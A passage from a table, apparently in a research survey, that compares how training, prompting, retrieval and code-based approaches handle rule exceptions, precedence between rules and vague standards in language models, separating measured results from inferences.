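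| Exception, such as R2 | Measured: the best-trained agents completed 47% to 85% of tasks with three levels of conditions, depending on the model | Measured: models applied 35% of exceptions correctly in deliberately difficult scenarios | Measured: the search that Deußer and colleagues built missed 23% of relevant passages. Inferred: a missed exception can reverse a verdict | Measured: the system that Malik and colleagues built had an F1 score of 74%, against 42% to 43% for prompting. Inferred: exceptions would benefit too |
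| Precedence, such as R3 limiting R2 | Inferred: needs training cases for each conflict between rules | Measured: a stated ranking of rules made three of six judges more consistent and two less | Inferred: fails if the search misses either of the conflicting rules | Measured: Li and colleagues traced 45% of failures to mistakes about structure. Inferred: reliable once someone has tested the code |
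| Vague standard, such as politeness | Measured: a trained classifier of offensive posts got 80% right without instructions, against 75% for the untrained model with them | Measured: experts' criteria added 22 to 28 points over judges' own criteria, as Zhang and colleagues found | Inferred: similar past decisions may help more than the wording of the rule | Inferred: adds little, because a model still has to decide whether the standard is met |
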